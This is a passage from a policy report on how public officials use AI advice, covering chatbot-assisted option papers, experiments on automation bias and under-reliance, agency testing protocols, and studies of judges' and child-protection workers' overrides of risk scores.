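A skewed list can still be useful. In a very small pilot, RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) found that AI-generated policy ideas were a better start for discussion than a blank page. The procedure below keeps that benefit and makes gaps in the list easier to notice. It draws partly on guidelines by Helming and Marsh in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026), also from AlgorithmWatch.

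Before opening a chatbot, an official should write down the goal, the people affected, the criteria for a good option and any options she can already think of. She should send this to a colleague so that both can later see what the chatbot changed. Her own list of options matters because, as the Institute for Government warns, models tend to give standard answers unless the user pushes for others. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) also found that models systematically fail on counterintuitive policy findings, so a chatbot may undervalue an option that works but sounds wrong.

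Officials should ask the chatbot the same question in several wordings, each in a new chat. One version should leave out the minister's name and views, and at least one should state the opposite worry to the minister's. Others can take the position of each group affected. In an example from Helming and Marsh, a question about the "best" way to reduce traffic produces a suggestion of a congestion charge, while a question about limiting costs for low-income commuters produces a suggestion of more public transport.

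Officials can put the same question to several models, because rewording it for one model may not reveal that model's general leanings. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites research on political questionnaires in which the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variation in results and the phrasing under 2 percent. Wording may well matter more in option papers, which are less abstract than questionnaires.

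Officials can check which options drop out when the wording of a request or the model changes. For example, a transport official could put three wordings of the same request to each of three models, ask for five options each time, and count how many of the nine lists include each option.

| Option | Neutral wording (3 lists) | Low-income commuters (3 lists) | Small businesses (3 lists) | Official's own list |
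|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| More buses | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| AI-controlled traffic lights | 3 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Deliveries at night | 0 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Staggered school hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The official would have missed night deliveries if she had used only the neutral wording, and staggered school hours if she had relied only on the chatbots. AI-controlled traffic lights appear in eight lists, but these are not eight independent endorsements, because models that share a bias will repeat the same suggestion. The option still has to meet the criteria she wrote at the start.

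Requesting more lists reduces the chance of missing an option. If an option appears in a share p of lists, and the lists are independent, the chance that n lists all miss it is (1 − p)^n. An option that appears in 30 percent of lists has a 70 percent chance of being absent from one list, but only a 4 percent chance of being absent from all nine if the official requests nine. Real lists resemble one another, so the true risk is higher, and repetition cannot find an option that the models never produce. The official should also submit the same wording more than once. If two identical requests produce lists as different as two separate wordings do, the differences between wordings may be random.

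The policy file should contain each chatbot prompt and answer, the date, and the model and its version, because an update can change the answers. It should also show which options the chatbot added and why the official dropped any. Helming and Marsh also want one named person to be responsible for how the team used the chatbot and another to check the record. The checker should ask about options that were left out, since readers of the finished paper can't see them.

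Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on models, but nobody appears to have tested it on option papers. Loi's ratings show that changing a source can expose an unstable assessment, and Carvão and colleagues' work shows that a second model can include provisions that the first omitted. It is unknown whether making these comparisons, writing criteria first or recording prompts helps officials produce better papers. Helming and Marsh report no trial of their guidelines. A warning about bias may not be enough, since participants in Fisher and colleagues' study who noticed the bias seemed no less affected by it. Comparing the lists at least gives officials specific missing options to consider.

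## Testing whether staff notice wrong advice

Researchers test whether people notice wrong advice by deliberately giving it to them. They use cases where the right answer is known to the researchers, or where participants can see evidence against the advice. Most of these experiments have tested members of the public, students or private-sector staff, and few have tested public officials.

### Three Dutch experiments

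In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to act as board members of a secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the school could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. About half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

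The evaluations and scores always conflicted. One teacher scored only 4 but had a positive or mixed evaluation, while the teacher with the worst evaluation scored 6 or 8. Anyone who followed the scores would therefore dismiss the teacher who scored 4.

| Sample | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
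| Study 2: 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies are small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants did. In all three studies, most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

Study 2 also tested selective adherence. Some participants saw the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for the teacher with the lowest score. Others saw a typical Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent followed the score against the teacher named El Amrani, compared with 8.6 percent when the teacher had a typical Dutch surname.

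This difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, p is 0.083. Most of the difference came from the consultants' advice, which participants followed in 12.9 percent of cases against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2 percent against the Dutch one. They followed the algorithm's score in 11.6 and 10.6 percent of cases. The study was too small to show whether these two gaps really differ, but the algorithm's gap of one percentage point is little evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

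The civil servants in study 3 showed the opposite pattern. They followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in 5.0 percent of cases and against the Dutch teacher in 8.3 percent.

### The childcare benefits scandal as an explanation

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' results mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk benefit applications, and nationality was one of its criteria. Employees checked the flagged applications by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the civil servants took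 the survey in February.

The scandal clearly shows that a manual check can fail to stop a discriminatory tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also see it as an example of selective adherence, but we would need to know how often employees dismissed the flag for other families to establish that.

A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent the consultants, not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the scandal, rather than inherent distrust, made the others wary. But the margin of error in this smaller group is almost 5 points, so the true gap could be as large as the 3.8 points in the full sample.

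Two other things could explain the absence of selective adherence. Civil servants may be better than the public at setting prejudice aside, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other studies have found discrimination by officials. Participants may also have given the answers they thought they should, especially since the survey panel had links to the government. Nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. This matters to agencies because staff who were only giving acceptable answers may act differently on real files, and if staff did learn from the scandal, the effect may fade.

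### What a comparison with a human expert cannot show

Comparing an algorithm with a human expert shows whether people defer more to a score because a machine produced it. Testing whether they rely too much on both sources would also require a third group that sees no score.

When the score came from the algorithm, 4.8 percent of the civil servants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, but 6.0 percent dismissed a teacher whom neither the score nor the evaluation ranked last. So the few who seemed to follow the algorithm may have been careless rather than influenced by the score.

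The experiments also had no right answer. A participant who believed the score was 95 percent accurate had a good reason to trust it over a few lines from a personnel officer. The large majority who rejected the score may therefore have relied on it too little.

Participants saw the evidence against the score right beside it on the screen. Officials often have to open a file to find such evidence, and automation bias can mean that they don't look. Each participant also made only one decision with an unfamiliar tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more after repeatedly using a tool that performs well.

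### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each of 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions with known answers about California's food assistance programme. One group received no advice. The caseworkers were from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and help people apply for benefits but do not decide applications. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer depends on the client's age and disability status.

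Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions without a chatbot, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

| Chatbot | Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
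| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but those with the best chatbots scored more than 20 points lower than if they had accepted every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers working alone got 22 percent right. Those with a chatbot that was always right got 65 percent, when they could have got 100 percent by copying it.

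To measure the effect of individual suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which they had both a correct and a wrong suggestion. The last row of the table, calculated from their results, shows how accurate a chatbot must be for its correct suggestions to make up for its wrong ones.

| Caseworkers' accuracy | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
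| Without a suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% |
| With a wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| With a correct suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| Chatbot accuracy needed to break even | 81% | 56% | 17% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by roughly two thirds. Correct suggestions raised accuracy on those questions by only 10 points, so a chatbot has to be right about four times for each error to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On hard questions, even a chatbot that is usually wrong could help, because caseworkers working alone rarely knew the answer.

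These break-even points are approximate, partly because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also sorted questions by difficulty using the same 31 caseworkers whose scores served as the baseline. A question that several of them happened to guess correctly could count as easy, which makes the harm on easy questions and the benefit on hard ones look somewhat larger than they are.

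The results show both automation bias and under-reliance. Most caseworkers could answer the easy questions unaided, so those who accepted a wrong suggestion on one often had the knowledge to reject it. A wrong answer to a hard question is weaker evidence of automation bias, since a caseworker who doesn't know the rule has nothing to check the suggestion against. Caseworkers also under-relied on the AI, answering wrongly about a third of the time when it gave a correct suggestion for a hard question.

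Caseworkers were poor at judging the chatbot. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed about 70 percent of its suggestions, and they did not agree with good chatbots significantly more often than with bad ones. Someone who accepts suggestions at a fixed rate, whatever their quality, will both accept many wrong ones and reject many correct ones.

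Gosciak and colleagues think caseworkers ignored correct suggestions because they didn't trust the chatbot. They propose showing staff its accuracy, or quoting the policy so staff can check the answer. Inattention is another possible reason, since 37 percent of participants failed a test of whether they had read the instructions carefully. Caseworkers with the chatbot also spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, compared with 38 for those without it.

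The test differed from real use in several ways. Participants could not consult a manual or search the internet, which would have helped them catch errors. They also didn't have to write their own prompts, and experts had chosen the most helpful correct suggestions and the most plausible wrong ones. Participants said only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

### Advice that discriminates

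An AI tool can predict well and still give advice that an official should reject because it discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would reject such advice. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

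Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that also used gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

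The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. Their own preferences may explain the difference. They favored men and women almost equally, but Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

Although participants were "equally likely" to follow either AI's advice, they may not have followed it often. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Commission, wrote in an early summary of the study that participants "largely ignored AI advice". But the published paper reports that the discriminatory AI influenced choices, and that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Human review therefore failed in two ways, and replacing the discriminatory AI with the fair one would have fixed only part of the problem.

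This experiment does not cleanly test whether people notice wrong advice, because the researchers had warned participants about it. The generic AI also predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91 percent versus 85), and participants' pay depended on performance, so some may have knowingly accepted discrimination for a better prediction. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals often put their company's interests before fairness and needed clearer guidelines on when to override the AI. Training them to spot errors would not solve that problem.

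### Training and expertise

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a suggestion, and they could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the suggestion against the picture.

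When the AI was wrong in these easier rounds, members of the public switched to its suggestion about 18 percent of the time, and cadets about 8 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The paper's lower figures of 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

The paper reports that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45 percent of trials for the public and 44 percent for the cadets. These figures may not measure under-reliance, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The paper says it analyzed only advice that contradicted that answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 percent of them, would produce about 1,580 trials with advice, whether or not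 the AI agreed, and the paper reports 1,592. If agreeing advice was included, a participant who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The result for wrong advice doesn't have this problem. Wrong advice can change a correct answer only if the person already had one. Cadets were right more often in the practice rounds, 77 percent of the time compared with 52 percent, so they had more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

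Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. West Point also selects its students, and more of them had studied science or engineering. Among all participants, knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

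The cadets paid more attention than the public did to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when they read that it had been tested extensively, and 4.6 percent when they read that it was still being tested. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as better-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were responding to a claim they couldn't check. An agency that tells its staff how well a tool has performed should make sure that the figure is true for the cases those staff handle.

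Job experience seems to offer little protection against wrong advice. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had four years of experience on average, but those with more scored only slightly better. Familiarity with a tool may not help either if staff never find out which of its suggestions were wrong.

### Whether online samples overstate the problem

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed experiments on AI systems that explain their advice or talk with the user. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These participants had no stake in the judgments they made, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and they earned more by working quickly. Two other studies tested people with relevant expertise, but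 on tasks outside their work.

Studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker automation bias, and the four that found none were all of this type. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no reason to check the advice. This is plausible but based on few studies, since only 12 of the 41 they reviewed tested the system's intended users. Their categories of studies that found automation bias also add up to ten instead of nine. Counting studies ignores the size of each effect, and a small study of experts could easily miss a real effect.

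The Dutch experiments fit this explanation, since civil servants followed the algorithm's score less than half as often as members of the public. The caseworker trial fits it less well, because wrong suggestions made participants' answers much worse even though they worked in the field and the questions were based on real errors in benefit cases.

A likely reason is that the Dutch participants could see the contrary evidence, while the caseworkers had to remember the rule. If that is right, experiments with online workers probably overstate how often officials accept advice that conflicts with a file in front of them. Those experiments may be a better guide to what officials do when checking the advice takes effort or requires knowledge they lack. No experiment has tested this by giving officials the same cases with the evidence either on the screen or hard to find in the file.

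### A protocol for an agency's own test

An agency can build on the planted-error test outlined earlier, which uses practice cases with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. Each official should see only one version of each case, chosen at random. The agency needs the human-expert version from the Dutch experiments only if it wants to know whether the word "algorithm" itself affects its staff.

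Test cases should come from the agency's own work, ideally from errors that audits have found. Two experienced officials should answer each case independently, and the agency should drop any case on which they disagree. Planted errors should resemble the tool's real errors. Gosciak and colleagues ran language models on each question at several settings and chose the most plausible wrong answer, if there was one. They got usable wrong answers for only 35 of their 89 questions, so an agency should start with more cases than it needs.

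Some planted errors should be omissions, in which the tool fails to flag a problem that is visible in the file. The West Point experiment had no omissions, so it tested whether people follow wrong advice but not whether they miss problems the tool doesn't flag. In some cases, the evidence that the tool is wrong should be on the first screen, and in others the official should have to open a document to find it. If the software records who opened the document, the agency can distinguish staff who never opened it from those who did and still followed the tool.

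The agency also needs both easy and hard cases, and experts are not very good at telling them apart. In the caseworker trial, 39 percent of the questions that experts had rated as easy turned out not to be easy. To sort the cases, a small group of staff who won't take the main test should first answer all of them without advice. Using a separate group also avoids the exaggeration that affected the caseworker results.

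A test with 30 cases per official could look like this:

| Cases for each official | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 easy cases | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 hard cases | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The tool is right in 18 of the 24 cases with advice, or 75 percent. If the real tool is much more accurate, the agency should add cases with correct advice to match its accuracy. The agency should also randomize the order of the cases because people speed up as they go.

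With 60 officials, this design produces 180 decisions on easy cases with wrong advice and 180 on easy cases without advice. If the results are similar to the caseworkers', the agency can estimate the harm from wrong advice on easy cases to within about 11 percentage points, allowing for some similarity between answers from the same person. That is precise enough to detect a drop as large as the caseworkers' 45 points, but not a drop of 5 points.

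The results should not be used to judge individuals. An official who follows wrong advice half the time has a one-in-eight chance of rejecting it in all three easy cases. Judging each person fairly would take at least 20 cases with wrong advice, and even then the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

The agency should report the harm from wrong advice separately from the failure to use correct advice, and break both down by easy and hard cases. A single accuracy figure could hide a serious problem with either. If wrong advice does most of its harm on easy cases, the agency could stop showing advice for those cases. If staff ignore correct advice on hard cases, they may need a quick way to check it, such as a link to the relevant rule.

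The same test can show whether training works, if the staff who take the course first are chosen at random. It has to measure both how often staff follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because a course can reduce one error while increasing the other. In an invented example, a tool is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and staff follow 80 percent of its correct advice and 50 percent of its wrong advice. They decide about 76 cases correctly. A course on the dangers of AI then makes them more suspicious of all the tool's advice, and both rates fall by 15 percentage points. Staff now follow wrong advice less often, but they decide only 65 cases correctly.

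A test for selective adherence needs many more decisions. The agency can change the name in otherwise identical cases, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did. It would need about 1,070 decisions for each type of name to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like theirs (8.6 versus 12.3 percent). Their second study had about 400. A small agency would have to pool its results with those of other agencies that use the same tool.

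Before the test, the agency should tell staff that some of the advice may be wrong, as it may be in their normal work, without revealing how often. Afterwards, it should go through the correct answers with everyone, so that nobody applies a planted error to a real case.

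## Deciding when to overrule the tool

In a real case, unlike in a practice test, nobody knows which advice is wrong, and the official has to decide whether her doubts justify an override. An override can replace a correct recommendation as easily as a wrong one, so frequent overrides don't necessarily improve decisions, even if a manager welcomes them as proof that staff think for themselves.

Overriding the tool helps when the official knows something relevant that the tool does not, and uses that knowledge consistently. For example, a call screener may hear a teacher describe a fresh injury when the tool uses only old records. If she acts on that information on Monday but dismisses a similar case on Friday because she is tired, her decisions depend partly on chance.

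### One override rate, different results

In an invented example, a tool recommends one of two decisions in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 800. Officials overrule it in 100 cases. The effect on errors is

change in errors = correct recommendations overruled − wrong recommendations overruled.

| Which 100 cases officials overrule | Wrong recommendations overruled | Correct recommendations overruled | Errors in 1,000 cases |
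|---|---|---|---|
| None (officials always follow the tool) | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Cases picked at random | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| Cases where new evidence contradicts the tool | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| Cases that resemble a recent tragedy | 10 | 90 | 280 |

The last three rows all have an override rate of 10 percent. Random overrides do harm because four in five of the recommendations were right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. That gets harder to achieve as tools improve. If the tool were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, 100 overrides that corrected all 50 of its errors would also reverse 50 right recommendations, leaving the number of errors unchanged.

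When one error is worse than the other, the break-even point moves:

share of overrides that must be right = cost of the error an override can cause / (cost of the error it can cause + cost of the error it can correct).

Suppose the agency running a child-protection hotline considers missing a child in danger five times as bad as a needless investigation. Workers who overrule a recommendation not to investigate need to be right more than one time in six for their overrides to do more good than harm, while those who overrule a recommendation to investigate need to be right more than five times in six. The agency should therefore judge the two kinds of override separately.

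### Bail judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the quality of judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city, using 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020, decided by 62 judges. Judges received a report on each defendant with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The report also recommended release or detention, and it recommended detention for everyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of defendants.

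The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Judges still overruled 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent of all recommendations. As in Kentucky, the recommendation influenced judges even though they often overruled it.

A judge can overrule the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Only the disagreement tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the tool would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores:

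effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people she released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share.

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who only prefers a different cut-off has an effect of zero. A positive effect means she chose worse than the tool.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

The last term in that formula includes people whom the judge detained, so the selective labels problem arises again. Angelova and colleagues use the court's rota to solve it. Judges take shifts around the clock, so chance largely determines which judge is assigned to each defendant among those arrested at the same time and place. All the judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others.

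In an invented example, one judge releases 80 percent of defendants below a certain score, and 12 percent of those she releases commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 percent, and 13 percent of those commit misconduct. Extending the line through these two points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14 percent if the tool released the whole group. The researchers fitted such lines across all 62 judges for a range of scores. At the lower scores, at least one judge usually released everyone, so the lines did not have to extend far beyond the data.

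If the court had released everyone the tool recommended releasing, just over 80 percent of defendants, an estimated 13.8 percent would have committed misconduct. The judges released 83 percent, and the misconduct rate was 15.9 percent. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points of misconduct compared with using the tool to release the same share of defendants as each judge did.

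By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues (2025) report the same shares in the Review of Economic Studies version. Because these are shares of judges rather than of overrides, a judge who did worse than the tool may still have made many good overrides.

The 2023 draft also estimates that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the main finding, with a margin of error running from about 41 to 97 percent, compared with 78 to 100 percent.

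The main finding depends on the lines being roughly right. If the researchers had ignored the rota and assumed only the best or worst about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent. Extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge, which is more cautious, gives a share of at least 87 percent. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, which judges may care about more than missed appointments, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society.

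In the Dane County trial, by contrast, always following the tool would have made decisions worse. The two studies make different comparisons. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and judges demanded it in about 25 percent, so always following the tool would also have been harsher. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before comparing judges with the tool.

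### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no measurable difference either. So an agency can't find its best decision-makers by looking at override rates. These rates may be more informative in the private sector, since Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who more often overrode a test made worse hires.

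The researchers tested whether judges were using information the tool lacked by building a model that predicted the judges' own decisions from the tool's inputs. The better judges outperformed this model, so they probably had good reasons when they departed from their usual pattern. The weaker judges did worse than the model, which suggests that their departures mostly added random error.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that court staff had added to the report. They also overreacted after a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial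 resources. Judges who predicted misconduct more accurately also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so accuracy and fairness did not conflict here.

This description of the better judges is imprecise because the researchers counted a judge as better if the estimated chance that she did worse than the tool was below 90 percent. The group therefore includes judges who probably did worse. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group, but the study tested several characteristics, so this result could be due to chance.

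The weaker judges' more frequent use of money bail may also explain some of their poor results. When a judge sets money bail, release depends partly on whether the defendant can pay, so a judge can assess risk correctly and still see risky people released and harmless people jailed.

Above all, these judges had little to add, because they usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. Their record is a strong warning about officials who work from much the same file as the tool, but it applies less to officials who hear important facts the tool never receives.

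### Colorado's hotline workers

Child protection teams in Colorado heard the current allegation, which the tool's score left out. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, consulting the score was voluntary, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which it was available.

The score came without a recommendation, so strictly speaking, teams had nothing to override. They investigated about 30 percent of children, and the rate was almost the same at every score, with or without the tool. If the agency had treated every high score as a recommendation to investigate, it would have counted about 70 percent of its high-scoring cases as overrides and might have concluded that the tool was useless.

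Yet children did better when teams could see the score. In the latest version of the study, from February 2026, injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though this narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). All six hospital measures in the study's index of harm moved in the same direction, but none was significant alone. The share of children with extreme levels of harm fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. This is the strongest result statistically, but the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance.

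The improvement seems to have come from choosing different children, since the number of investigations did not rise. Children whom teams decided not to investigate later suffered less harm when the team had the score than when it did not, though the difference was 0.06 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Caseworkers found injuries in about 11 percent of the children investigated by teams with the score, compared with 6 percent for teams without it. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the team's notes contained words like "unclear".

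The results for Black children are in the same direction but come from only 170 children. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than a non-Black child with a similarly low score. With the tool, the rates were about the same. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is unreliable. The study also could not have detected a moderate rise in harm among the Black children whom teams no longer investigated.

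The latest version of this trial's paper is the best one to cite because it corrects two findings. Earlier drafts reported strong evidence that the tool narrowed gaps in harm between disadvantaged and other children, but a software error had overstated the statistical significance. Grimon and Mills now say that these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. They have also withdrawn their finding of a small change in how investigation rates varied with the score, which appeared only because they had included 544 children whose teams never consulted the tool.

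In a simulation, an algorithm deciding alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the tool did. Teams using the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, but the difference in child harm was not significant.

### Wrong scores and racial gaps in Allegheny County

One reason to overrule a score is that the software has miscalculated it. In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave the screening tool some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that differed from what the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment and found that workers followed the score less often when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers also had information from the call and the family's records, which probably helped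 them notice that something was wrong.

This is better evidence on real officials than most tests with planted errors, because nobody was watching for it at the time. But officials could follow wrong scores less often and still miss most of them. The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the correct calculation, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to what happens to a child.

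The county's tool also appears to have reduced racial gaps. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that after the county introduced the tool, disparities between Black and white children shrank in decisions to investigate, case openings and removals from home. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published a revised version in July 2026.

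A smaller gap does not show whether workers' overrides were good or bad. The gap can shrink because workers stop investigating Black families needlessly, investigate more white families, or miss more Black children in danger. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what happened to the children, as in the Colorado trial. Independent studies would also help, since Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped develop the tool.

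### An accidental experiment with mornings and afternoons

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar 1-to-20 score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the case management system, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This unplanned difference created two groups of cases to compare.

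Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to accept fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the accepted ones to an informal, less intrusive assessment. They found no corresponding increase for high-risk families. Over time, the effects faded even though teams consulted the tool more often. Teams may have already learned what they could from the score, or they may have looked at it and made the decisions they would have made without it.

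The paper is inconsistent about its method and results. It describes comparing the gap between mornings and afternoons before and after the launch, but its limitations section reports that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams accepted 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. That alone would suggest that the tool increased investigations. In the regression with the most controls, using the tool was associated with a rate of formal investigation 6 percentage points higher for the lowest-risk families, which is the opposite of the paper's summary. The study therefore can't show which way the score moved decisions. The modest, fading effects it found do resemble those of Kentucky's bail recommendation.

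### When the tool predicts something else

Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the score predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did, and suggest that a policy based on it would perform better. But the teams had to decide whether an allegation met the legal standard for an investigation, not predict removals. An investigation can lead to a removal, or to help that prevents one.

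The bail study has less of this problem because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But its data record arrests, not crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. A judge who discounts an old arrest for that reason may be correcting the score, yet the same bias in later arrests could make her override look like a mistake. Angelova and colleagues note that sentencing is even harder to evaluate, since judges may pursue several aims at once.

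In child protection, people dispute which outcome a tool should predict. Removing a child from home is partly the agency's own decision, so a model trained on removals learns how the agency has treated families as well as which children were in danger. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the human rights data analysis group HRDAG, describes an audit of the Allegheny tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). HRDAG objects that some of the tool's predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families, who have no way to clear themselves. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that design choices like these can work as policy decisions.

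Defenders of the tools reasonably answer that agencies need to predict an outcome that appears in their records, and that removal from home is one of the firmer signs of serious concern. In Colorado, children with higher scores also had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. The developers had no access to those hospital records, so the score does more than reproduce the agency's habits.

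Even a perfect prediction of harm would not show which families an investigation would help. In Colorado, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have achieved little. A worker who passes over such a child is judging whether another investigation would help, which the model does not predict. An agency that counts her decision as a failure to follow the tool will misjudge her.

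Families in Allegheny County and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press report published by the Pulitzer Center, so they can do little to correct them. If a score is based on a false or outdated record, the worker may be the only person able to notice.

### When to encourage overrides and when to restrict them

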